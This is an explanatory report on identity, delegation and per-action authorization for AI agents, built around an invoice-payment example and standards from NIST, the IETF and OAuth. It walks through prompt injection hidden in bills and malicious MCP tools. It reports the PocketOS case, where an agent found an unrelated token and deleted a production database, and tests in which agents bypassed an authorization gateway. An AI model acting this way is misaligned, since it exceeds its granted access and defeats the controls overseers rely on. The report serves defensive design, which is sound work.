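NIST and CISA also relaxed the December 2025 draft after receiving nearly 250 public comments (MeriTalk, *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*). The draft would have required special hardware for signing tokens in the most sensitive systems, but the final version lets cloud providers isolate the signing process in other ways. More providers can therefore comply, but auditors have a less clear-cut test. According to Biometric Update, the guidance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement makes it mandatory, and it includes only high-level considerations for AI agents.

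### NIST's ten tenets, October 2026

NIST turned to agents specifically in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. By then it was writing "SI" instead of "AI", as the September executive order required. The post sets out ten tenets for both companies and consumers. Biometric Update summarizes their main demands, which would apply to Ana's company like this:

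| What the tenets ask for | At Ana's company |
|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | A payment record names both the invoices agent and Ana |
| The company can trace the agent to whoever started it | If Ana leaves, someone can find the agents she launched |
| Access is minimal | The agent can pay approved bills but can't read personnel files |
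| Access is temporary and revocable | Its permission ends with the task, and an administrator can withdraw it sooner |
| People step in when the stakes rise | The agent pays routine bills alone, but a manager approves 42,000 dollars |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The agent can request any payment, but other software applies the limits |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | The log is outside the agent's reach and reveals tampering |

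The demand for human involvement is compatible with the August warning about too many approvals if the company requires approval only for decisions that matter. It would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a manager who reviews every payment above 40,000 dollars might handle two a week, while a limit of 40 dollars would bring back the fatigue that NIST warned about.

According to Biometric Update, NIST expects companies to combine several of the tenets to stop a confused deputy. One example is the bill with a hidden instruction, in white text, to replace the supplier's account number. Under limited delegation, the agent receives only part of Ana's authority. Under least privilege, it can pay suppliers for this task but can't edit their bank details. The company keeps its rules outside the agent, so nothing in the bill can rewrite them. Ordinary software makes the access decision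 and always gives the same answer to the same request, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. If the agent tries to change the account number, the request fails.

This works because paying a bill doesn't require editing a supplier's details. If the company also had the agent update suppliers' bank details, its rules would have to allow some of those changes. The company would then need another way to tell a genuine change from the attacker's, such as calling a phone number already on file.

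NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Its August post suggests where some of the gaps are. NIST describes work on consumer agents as early and methods for passing limited authority along a chain of agents as still in development, and says there may be no standards for deciding when to involve a person.

The tenets will guide demonstrations at the NCCoE and eventually a practice guide like its one for zero trust. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the vendor Xage Security, writes in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* that the centre outlined a demonstration with software development agents in September. But the tenets appear in a NIST blog post, which doesn't bind agencies as an OMB memorandum does, and they have no deadline like the one for phishing-resistant logins.

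David Soto, head of security at Trellix, called the government's efforts on agents "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* He wants officials to amend existing rules to explain what they mean for agents. OMB mentioned AI in its 2019 memorandum, so the government started earlier than his remark suggests, but the memorandum lacks the detail he wants.

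Agencies will also need ways to stop an agent that has already gone wrong. NIST discussed this with more than 400 people at a workshop in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes the resulting report. Disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent that also has access to tools and services elsewhere, so participants discussed withdrawing its credentials and permissions. Responders would first have to notice the problem, but monitoring designed for networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behavior.

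## Why an AI agent is a different kind of caller

Suppose Ana's company replaces the invoices service with an AI agent and leaves every access rule unchanged. The agent runs on the same finance machines, in the same Kubernetes namespace and under the same service account, so SPIRE issues it the invoices certificate. Two engineers have reviewed the software around the model, and the build system has recorded where that software came from. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to payments, attaches Ana's token and is allowed to pay bills up to her $10,000 limit.

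On Monday the agent reads a bill for 4,200 dollars from the paper supplier and pays it. On Tuesday it reads a second bill for the same amount, but on page two the supplier asks customers to pay the next two instalments in advance, so the agent makes three payments of 4,200 dollars. Only the bill differs between the two days. The certificate, the code and Ana's authority are the same, and every payment goes to a known supplier and stays under her limit.

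The old invoices service would have made only one payment on Tuesday, because its code sent a single payment when Ana clicked "approve" and did nothing with the text on page two.

### From a program's name to its behaviour

A rule such as "invoices may submit payments" depends on being able to predict what a program will do from its name. BeyondProd supports that prediction by tying the name to code that a reviewer can read, and a company that knows roughly what the invoices program will request can give it a fairly broad permission. The prediction is less reliable for an AI agent, because the agent's code sends text to a model and carries out whichever tool call comes back. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, since the model picks the tool and fills in the details while the agent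 is running. The paper calls workload identity "necessary and not sufficient" for such a caller.

Their claim is too strong for some agents. Ana's company knows which tools it has connected. If the only payment tool takes a bill number and pays each bill only once, in the recorded amount and to the recorded account, the agent has few ways to misuse it. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that simpler controls are enough when an agent has a few fixed actions that are known beforehand and no outside party needs proof of what it did. An agent with a command line, by contrast, can compose almost any request its machine can send. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is building a control system for agents, and their paper presents design reasoning rather than test results. But a reader can check this part of the argument by looking at an agent's code.

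An agent's next action depends on its model, its prompt (the standing instructions its developers wrote), its tools, its memory of earlier tasks and the material it has just read. It also depends on chance, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), the same query with the same memory can produce different outputs. Ana's company could test the agent on Tuesday's bill and see it make one payment, then find three payments in the accounts the next day.

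In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four things people mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running program, and the authority it has from a person. SPIFFE certificates cover the running program. Such a certificate, they write, "authenticates the container and not the content". SPIRE would renew the same certificate even if someone had rewritten the agent's prompt.

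### Services and people are unpredictable too

Ordinary services also process text that attackers have written. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a supplier's name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Companies have put services on the internet despite this risk for decades, so perhaps they can manage agents the same way.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the supplied text so that the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives its prompt and the document it is processing as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.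 Developers can label the document as data or train the model to favour its prompt, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create a firm boundary.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but an agent does seem different in kind from an ordinary service. A service that runs a supplier's text as a command has a bug that a programmer can remove. An agent has to interpret suppliers' text to do its job, so no single line of code is at fault if it obeys a command in that text.

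The comparison with people is more accurate. Ana can misread a bill or believe a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account. Companies guard against such mistakes with spending limits, second approvals and audits, and they can apply all three to an agent. Most of the differences between Ana and an agent are of degree. An agent works faster and may keep going after a refusal. Oswal and Cadeddu write that a person who is refused reads the error and stops, whereas an agent tends to retry. They therefore designed their log of unrecognized actions to keep one row per type of action, so that an agent stuck in a loop couldn't fill it.

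A company can also run a thousand copies of one agent. A sentence that misleads one copy will probably mislead many of the others, whereas a forged letter that fools Ana may not fool her colleague. Ana can also lose her job or face prosecution, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal standing of its own, so a person or company has to answer for what it does.

Defenders of zero trust can also reply that it never assumed good behaviour. A vice president of the security vendor Cato Networks argues in SC Media that agents will sometimes fail, but that the damage stays within the access they were given. NIST's definition likewise assumes that attackers have already entered the network, and its 2020 guidance warned that someone might trick a software agent. On this view, an agent that pays too much is a compromised caller like any other.

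The reply is right about the principle, but companies write access rules that rely on limits in the caller's code. "Invoices may submit payments up to Ana's limit" was a tolerable rule partly because the old service's code paid only after a click, only once, and only the amount on Ana's screen. No access rule required those restrictions, so they disappear when the agent takes over, and the same permission gives the caller much more freedom. To restore them, the company has to write them as rules that the payments service or its proxy can enforce, such as one payment per approved bill.

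David C suggests judging an agent's tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. A hijacked invoices service could do just as much harm, but the attacker would first have to find a flaw or steal a credential. He may only have to send Ana a bill to influence the agent.

### Attesting the model, the prompt and the tools

If a program's name gives too little information about an agent, a company can add more details to the agent's identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), written by contributors from companies such as Google, Intel and Amazon, proposes this for agents that do higher-risk work. Each of these agents would have a signed manifest, a file listing details such as the hash of its code, its version and who signed it. A company could also require evidence of the model's version and provider, and record the agent's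 tools and configuration.

The most demanding version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates a program from other software on the machine. At Ana's company it would work like this:

1. The agent's software starts inside the protected area, which measures the software and creates a new key pair.
2. The processor produces a signed statement that ties the key to those measurements.
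3. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived certificate, which can be a SPIFFE one.
4. The payments service verifies the certificate and the attestation before it accepts a request.

If the loaded model doesn't match the manifest, the system blocks the agent from high-impact actions and starts revoking its access. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, has a similar aim and defines attestation to include proof of an agent's integrity and origin.

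The coalition doesn't list the prompt among the details to attest, though a company could treat it as part of the configuration. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that both the prompt and the tool descriptions should be protected the way companies protect code. The model learns what a tool does from its description. If someone adds "call this twice to confirm" to the payments tool's description, the agent may pay every bill twice, even though no code has changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) mentions an existing scheme, ETDI, that authenticates versioned tool definitions so that an agent can detect such changes.

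How much attestation helps depends on who can change each part and when:

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Who might change it | Would attestation reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The code around the model | An engineer or an intruder | Yes, because the hash would no longer match |
| A model on the company's own machines | Someone who replaces the file | Yes |
| A model that an outside provider runs | The provider | Only if the provider supplies evidence |
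| The prompt and tool descriptions | Anyone who can edit them | Yes, if the manifest covers them |
| The agent's memory | The agent, during earlier tasks | Not usually, because memory changes in normal use |
| Bills and emails | Anyone who can write to Ana | No |

The coalition treats a swapped model and a prompt injection as separate threats for this reason. In a prompt injection, the attacker uses new text to steer the approved model while it runs with the approved prompt. Even a complete manifest would have matched in every detail on Tuesday, when the agent paid three instalments. The supplier could sign its bills, but the signature would prove only who wrote the bill, not whether the agent should follow the request on page two.

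The coalition warns that "static identity alone is insufficient" and recommends rules that also depend on the current task and recent behaviour. Its sample rule for an invoice agent permits a payment of up to 5,000 if the agent is acting for an accounts payable analyst, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. All three of Tuesday's payments would pass unless the risk score reflected the earlier ones.

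Attestation can still help after something goes wrong. If the agent pays the wrong account, investigators need to know whether the model chose badly, someone altered a tool description, or an attacker compromised a library. A record of the exact versions in use would rule out some of these explanations. Oswal and Cadeddu describe the problem as unsolved, and their own system doesn't yet check an agent's components when it requests permission to act.

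Stronger identity verification can also backfire when agents rely on one another. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that could see the displayed identities of other agents. Proving that those identities were genuine increased "terminal harm", one of the study's eight measures of vulnerability, in every harness (the software around the model). The paper attributes this to the proof making the names more credible. Hiding the identities improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of harness and measure. The tests used only one model, Minimax-M3, so others may react differently. But a payment agent could make the same mistake by treating a verified message from the invoices agent as proof that the bill was correct.

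### The PocketOS database deletion, April 2026

An agent can misuse its access without any attacker. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, is the fullest first-hand account of one such case. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests its software. The agent came across a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

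The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the production database. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from card payments, calendars and emails. He wrote that Railway stored its backups in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps off-site backups and had recovered all the data. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to the Financial Express.

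A better-behaved agent would have asked Crane before deleting anything, or at least checked which environment the volume belonged to. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it said it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterward to answer his question. One of the rules forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and read literally it doesn't cover deleting a volume through Railway's API.

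Crane had paid for Anthropic's top model and given it explicit safety rules. He concluded that a prompt is only advice, and that API gateways and token systems have to enforce the rules. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but they still make them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes Claude Opus 5 destroying a production database that it had mistaken for a test one.

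Narrower permissions could have stopped the request no matter how the agent behaved. Crane and Railway disagree about whether those permissions were available to PocketOS. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but he admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

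Even the narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed it to manage the domains of its live service, the token would have required access to the production environment, where the database was. Only a token limited to domain operations would certainly have been unable to delete the volume, and none of the account, workspace or project tokens that Abdelwahab describes is limited that way.

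Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reports. An inventory of the agent's approved connections, such as the one CISA recommends, would have missed this token. To find it, PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could read. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard. If that delay had been in place, Crane could have undone the agent's deletion.

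Identity checks would have changed less. Abdelwahab writes that Railway authenticated and honoured the request just as it would have for an automated deployment script. The token was a bearer token, so it worked for the agent as well as for the program it was meant for. If Railway had also required proof that the caller held a private key, the token alone would have been useless, though the agent might have found the key on the same computer. If the agent had had its own identity, Railway could have distinguished it from Crane and his scripts. But if PocketOS had given that identity permission to delete volumes, Railway would have verified the agent correctly and still deleted the database.

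## Identity and delegated authority for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Railway could not tell PocketOS's agent from Crane's own scripts, and the token the agent found worked for every operation in Railway's API. To avoid both problems, Ana's company has to decide whose name its invoices agent uses and whose permissions it has. The agent could use Ana's login, have its own account with standing permissions, or have its own identity and carry evidence that Ana has delegated part of her authority to it for one task.

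### Borrowed logins, standing accounts and delegation

Letting an agent use a person's login is the password sharing that NIST warned about in August 2026. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls it the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its contributors report that private equity firms have assistants reading merger documents under a partner's login, and that insurers have agents deciding claims under human adjusters' logins. The practice hides who acted and makes tools that look for hijacked accounts less reliable, because they are designed to track one person's behavior per login.

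If the agent has a standing account, its actions are logged separately from Ana's. But the account needs permission for everything the agent does for anyone, which is the weakness Tymshare's compiler had. The trainee isn't allowed to approve payments, but he can ask an agent that is, and the log won't record that he asked. Credentials for such accounts also tend to last too long. Members of the OpenID Foundation group found companies storing tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents, although the group recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes.

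With delegation, the agent uses its own identity and a short-lived token that also names Ana. The three arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | What the payment log records | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's borrowed login | Ana | Everything Ana can do, until someone changes her password and ends her sessions |
| The agent's standing account | The agent, but not who asked | Everything the agent may do for anyone, until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
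| The agent's identity plus a delegation | The agent and Ana | The permissions for one task for a few minutes, and only if he can also use the agent's private key |

The company can cut off an agent that has its own account or identity without locking Ana out. If the agent uses her login, she loses access too.

### A token that names Ana and the agent

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out a standard way to get such a token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 8693. It distinguishes delegation from impersonation, in which the service that receives the token can't tell the agent from Ana. For Ana's agent, delegation could work like this:

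1. SPIRE issues the agent a certificate for `spiffe://prod.example.com/invoices-agent`, as it would for any other service.
2. Ana signs in and gets a token. A field called `may_act` can name the agent as a party allowed to act for her.
3. The agent's software sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, both Ana's token and one that identifies the agent. It asks for a new token to use at payments and authenticates itself with its certificate.
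4. The server validates both tokens, checks whether this agent may act for Ana, and issues the new token.

If the server issues the token at 10:00, its main fields might be:

```
sub       ana
act.sub   spiffe://prod.example.com/invoices-agent
aud       payments
scope     approve
exp       10:05
cnf.jkt   fingerprint of the agent's public key
```

The `sub` field names the user, and `act` names the actor, the party using her authority. The `aud` and `exp` fields give the audience and the expiry time. The agent must authenticate itself in step 3 because, as Jones warns, anyone who stole Ana's token could otherwise exchange it for other tokens.

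The agent should also request a separate token for each service. If it requests one token with permission to read and approve at both the invoices and payments services, it is asking for all four combinations of service and permission, even if it only needs to read at one and approve at the other.

Exchanging a token doesn't link the new token to the old one. If the company cancels Ana's token at 10:01, the agent's token may keep working until 10:05, unless the company has built a separate way to revoke it.

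The last field, `cnf.jkt`, shows that the token can be used only with the agent's private key, unlike a bearer token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies how this works. The agent creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. For every request, the agent signs a new proof containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payments service checks these details and confirms that the key in the proof matches the one in the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it because he can't sign a proof.

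DPoP also protects against a dishonest service that receives a token and tries to use it elsewhere. An audience restriction can prevent this too, but Fett and colleagues report that many companies have found such restrictions too cumbersome.

As with SPIFFE's key-bound tokens, the proof doesn't protect the amount unless the company includes it, because DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body of the request.

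DPoP also doesn't help if an attacker can run code wherever the agent uses its key. The attacker could have the agent's software sign requests, or sign proofs with future dates to use elsewhere later. A server can block the post-dated proofs by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the server has just supplied. But an attacker who hides instructions in a bill doesn't need the token or the key, because the agent signs the resulting request.

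### Red Hat's demonstration

Red Hat's June 2026 post *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* describes a working system with many of these parts. The system runs on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, and lets users choose agents to summarize or review documents. Red Hat presents it as a demonstration of technology still in development, not a supported product.

When a user, Alice, gives a job to an agent called summarizer-tech, an Envoy sidecar intercepts her request. It exchanges her token with Keycloak, the system she signed in with, for one that names both her and the agent. The service that runs the agents forwards the new token to the document service, which verifies the signature and queries Open Policy Agent to check whether Alice and the agent may open the document. The agents contain no security code, so teams can add an agent without rewriting it, and administrators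 can narrow its access by changing a single rule.

The services authenticate one another with SPIFFE certificates that last an hour. But the certificate for this connection belongs to the service that runs the agents, and the agents appear only as names in tokens. An attacker who took over that service could therefore collect the delegated tokens of every agent it runs. Red Hat notes that Kagenti, the open-source software that manages the agents, can give an agent its own SPIFFE identity in some deployments.

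The tokens printed in the post put the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, the reverse of what the standard specifies. A service that followed the standard would read and log such a token as Alice acting for the agent. The printed tokens also have no audience, expiry time or DPoP key. They may be abridged, because one of the standards Red Hat lists is a token format that requires an audience and an expiry time.

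Outside services usually don't accept these tokens. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) adds a gateway that converts them into credentials for Amazon's S3 file storage. The gateway identifies the folders that both Alice and the agent may read, then requests credentials from Amazon limited to those folders. In the demonstration, the credentials last 15 minutes. Amazon enforces the limit on every request, so a later mistake in Red Hat's software can't widen it. Another user, Carol, shares no permissions with the agent, so the gateway rejects her request without contacting Amazon.

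Only the gateway holds the master credentials. A similar gateway might have kept PocketOS's agent from finding a powerful token in a file, provided nobody had left another copy there. But an attacker who took over the gateway would get the master credentials for every connected service. Some services also can't issue credentials this narrow. For Slack, Red Hat proposes that the gateway inspect the agent's calls and block any that the agent isn't allowed to make.

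### The intersection rule

In Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), an agent may do only what both the user and the agent have permission to do. In the demonstration, a user named Bob can open finance and administration documents, and an agent named summarizer-tech can open finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can open only finance documents and public ones. He can open three of the five documents himself but only two through the agent.

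Ana's company could add the current task as another limit:

effective authority = Ana's authority ∩ the agent type's authority ∩ the task

Suppose Ana asks the agent to handle invoice 118, a bill for 420 dollars from a cleaning firm. The limits combine like this:

| Action | Ana | This type of agent | This task | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All invoices | All invoices | Invoice 118 | Invoice 118 |
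| Approve | Up to $10,000 | Up to $500 | Invoice 118 | Invoice 118, up to $500 |

The agent may approve invoice 118 for 420 dollars. If a hidden line in the bill causes it to try to approve 4,200 dollars, the payments service refuses the request because this type of agent may approve no more than 500 dollars, even though Ana could approve 4,200 herself. If the agent then tries to approve invoice 119, a bill for 300 dollars, the service refuses again because that invoice isn't part of the task, although both Ana and the agent may approve bills of that size.

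The rule doesn't compare a request with the bill. The agent could still approve invoice 118 for 480 dollars, because that amount is below every limit.

An ordinary OAuth scope is a list of words such as "read approve", which is awkward for expressing "invoice 118, up to 500 dollars". Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let the agent's software ask for permission in structured fields, such as an action, an invoice number and a maximum amount. The authorization server can put the same fields in the token for the payments service to check.

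The intersection also requires a user. Red Hat's policy engine refuses any agent request without one, so it would block the monthly rent payment. A service mesh that requires a user's token on every call would block it too.

The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions apply when an agent works for a Slack channel whose twelve members have different access. If the agent gets only the permissions they all share, one trainee without approval rights would prevent it from approving anything. If it gets everyone's combined permissions, the trainee could use it to do things that only other members are allowed to do. Current standards cannot express either choice.

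### Chains of agents

The invoices agent might pass invoice 118 to a separate payment agent. Under the rule of attenuation, the payment agent can't receive more authority than the invoices agent has. Even if payment agents may normally approve up to $5,000, this one may approve only $500. Without attenuation, an agent can collect authority from several sources. In an OpenID Foundation example, an agent that can impersonate both an email agent and a finance agent effectively has the access of both.

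Token exchange can record the chain of delegation. The new token still names Ana as the user and lists the payment agent as the current actor. The invoices agent is nested inside the payment agent's entry as an earlier actor. But Jones specifies that earlier actors are "informational only" and that services must not use them in access decisions. Red Hat's policy engine does use them, and allows only the permissions that everyone in the chain has.

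The difference can change whether a payment is allowed. Suppose the new token names both agents but contains no amount. A payments service that follows the standard would apply Ana's limit of 10,000 dollars and the payment agent's limit of 5,000, and allow a payment of 4,200. Red Hat's engine would also apply the invoices agent's limit of 500 and refuse the payment. To get the same result under the standard, the authorization server has to write the lower limit into the token at each exchange.

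Two proposals from April 2026 try to fill gaps in the standard. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate a chain of actors over several exchanges. They propose six formats, some of which reveal less of the chain than others. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent way to describe the actor in different kinds of token, which existing standards don't provide.

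One of those kinds is the transaction token, a short-lived signed record of what started a request. Services inside a company pass it along with each call the request sets off. At Ana's company it could record her name, invoice 118 and 420 dollars. A hijacked service couldn't change the amount without invalidating the signature. The OAuth working group is developing these tokens partly for chains of agents, but in March 2026 the OpenID Foundation reported that few systems had implemented them.

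### Authority delegated and authority usable now

An agent's token may remain valid after something has gone wrong earlier in the delegation chain. Suppose Ana delegates invoice 118 to an invoices agent at 10:00, which passes the work to a payment agent. At 10:02, a monitoring system detects that the invoices agent has read a malicious bill. The payment agent's token is valid until 10:05, and nothing about the payment agent has changed, so a service that checks only the current caller will keep accepting its requests until the token expires.

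Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, address this by separating the authority an agent has received, which they call *D*, from the authority it can use at a given moment, *E*. The usable authority always stays within the delegated authority:

*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*

*C* is what the company currently allows for the chain of agents handling invoice 118. *K* is what its policy allows given the condition of the payment agent and of any earlier party that matters for the requested action. The company can make the invoices agent's condition relevant to payments but not to reading. After the report at 10:02, the payment agent could then still read invoice 118 but not pay it, and nobody would have to revoke its token.

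Before each request, the policy decision point verifies the caller and its chain of delegation and checks that the action is within *D*. It then looks up the condition of the relevant agents and applies the current restrictions. With the example policy, it would decide requests to pay like this:

| What the records contain | The payment agent's next request to pay |
|---|---|
| Every agent in the chain is normal | Allowed |
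| The invoices agent has a security problem | Refused |
| No recent record exists for the invoices agent | Refused |
| The payment agent has read something malicious, and policy restricts the branch | Refused |
| An agent outside this chain has a security problem | Allowed |

A problem with one agent also affects agents earlier in the chain. If the payment agent reads something malicious, the system reassesses the invoices agent's work on invoice 118 but leaves its unrelated work alone. It can also put the affected branch in "jail", where the agents may take only a few harmless actions, such as reading approved diagnostic material. Keeping the program away from other files and networks also requires a sandbox, because the rule only refuses requests.

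Khan and Syed argue for these rules but report no trials against attacks and no measurements of delay. They prove that usable authority never exceeds delegated authority, but this follows directly from defining *E* as an intersection that includes *D*. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could make similar decisions given the same information, and that only a direct comparison could show whether their model works better.

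The model depends on another system to detect the malicious bill, and if nothing detects it, every record stays normal and the payment goes through. A false alarm, or a monitoring system that stops sending records, would block legitimate payments. The model also can't recall money that left the account before 10:02.

### Standards still in draft

The IETF's work on agents is mostly in its Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wrote the main draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and last revised it on 6 July 2026. By 9 September, the group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The July text (IETF, 2026) explains how to apply WIMSE's work and OAuth to agents without defining a new protocol, and is also meant to identify gaps in those standards.

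IETF slides from the group's July 2026 meeting list seven other drafts, on subjects such as workload identifiers and mutual TLS. One, on workload identity practices, had reached review by an area director, one of the IETF's senior reviewers. Another, on workload credentials, was in last call, a final round of comments. These drafts could all still change, so a company that builds on them now may have to revise its software. The IETF minutes also record a call for an extra meeting on agents.

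Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. According to the OpenID Foundation, extensions to MCP's authorization rules for DPoP and for workload identities from other systems were still drafts in March 2026.

Authorization also doesn't show whether a tool's operator is honest. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a random fact each day, later changed its behaviour to steal data or manipulate other tools. MCP tool descriptions are usually unsigned, so an agent can't verify who wrote them. When a connection switches from HTTP to WebSocket, which keeps a channel open for messages in both directions, safeguards that inspect HTTP requests no longer monitor the messages.

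### The Drift token theft

The tokens stolen in August 2025 from Drift, the AI sales chat agent, allowed more than any one of its tasks required, as Kovalsky stresses in an account of the theft. Narrower permissions would have reduced what the thieves could take from each customer. For example, if Drift had needed to look up only one sales contact at a time, a token limited to that contact would not have given access to the rest of the customer's records.

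A five-minute lifetime would have made each stolen token useless soon after the theft. But software that works all day needs a credential for getting new tokens, and a thief who also steals that credential can keep renewing his access. DPoP would have blocked anyone who had only the tokens. If Drift had stored its private keys beside them, though, a thief who could read that storage could have taken both. If the keys had never left a security chip, he would have had to keep control of a machine that could use them.

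An audience restriction would have stopped a token for customer records from working at a customer's email service, but not at the records service itself. A separate identity for Drift would have helped its customers find the affected requests afterwards and revoke Drift's access without disabling an employee's account. It would not have exposed the thieves at the time, because their requests would still have used Drift's identity.

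## Authorizing each action of an AI agent: designs and test results

A delegated token can limit Ana's agent to one invoice and 500 dollars, but other software has to check each request against those limits. In most designs from 2025 and 2026, software outside the model holds each tool call until a policy decision point allows or denies it.

### One payment allowed, one refused and one sent to Ana

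*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke's company develops. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists the actions it may take, such as making payments, and the limits on them, such as a maximum amount. Before every tool call, the software that runs the agent sends the call to a decision service and waits for the answer.

Suppose Ana's company now lets its agent pay up to 5,000 dollars by itself, and up to Ana's own limit of 10,000 if she approves the payment. The agent may pay only suppliers on the books, at the account numbers on file. It reads the paper supplier's latest bill and tries to pay it. The decision service receives these details:

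```
subject    invoices-agent, acting for ana
action     pay
resource   bill 131
context    4,200 dollars, paper supplier, account ending 7702
```

It then follows these steps, adapted from Uchibeke's algorithm:

1. If the agent's passport has expired or someone has suspended it, refuse.
2. If the passport doesn't list payments, refuse.
3. If the company has no policy for payments, refuse.
4. If the call breaks a rule in that policy, refuse.
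5. If the call needs a person's approval, escalate it.
6. Otherwise, allow it.

| Tool call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,200 dollars to the account on file | Allow | The call meets every rule |
| Pay 4,200 dollars to an account number hidden in the bill | Refuse | The account isn't on file |
| Pay 7,800 dollars to the account on file | Escalate | The amount is above the agent's limit but below Ana's |

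If the payment is refused, the agent receives a reason it can pass on to Ana. If it is escalated, the enforcement point holds the payment and shows her the supplier, amount and account. It should take these details from the tool call, because a summary written by the agent could repeat a false claim from the bill. In March 2026, Uchibeke's reference software didn't yet support escalation, so companies had to build that step themselves.

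The enforcement point and the decision service may come from different vendors. AuthZEN, an interface standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the messages between them. A request has the four parts shown above, and the reply contains a true or false decision and optional details. To escalate the payment of 7,800 dollars, the service could reply "false" and add that Ana's approval is missing. AuthZEN doesn't standardize the authorization rules, so two services may answer the same request differently.

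### Ways around the check

The check covers only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent), *aiAuthZ* found that if the runtime's built-in tools for commands, files and web pages were still on, a model would skip the authorization gateway and use those tools to carry out the sensitive action. A check on an official "delete" tool would not have stopped PocketOS's agent either, because the agent called Railway's API directly.

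To close this gap, a company can turn off overlapping tools, put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keep all credentials on the gateway. *aiAuthZ* includes a program that searches an agent's configuration files for tools that would bypass the gateway. *aiAuthZ* also puts the gateway and its rules on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. Uchibeke's check starts inside the software that runs the agent, so an attacker who takes over that software can skip the check.

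The gateway in *aiAuthZ* also requires a signature on every message from a user, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. If the trainee writes "Ana has approved this" in a channel the agent reads, the agent still has only the trainee's permissions. In a test, the full design blocked all nine reconstructed incidents, but a version without signed messages blocked only four. The signatures don't help against hidden text in a bill, because the agent reads the bill in response to a genuine message from Ana.

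### Rules from people, from the task or from another model

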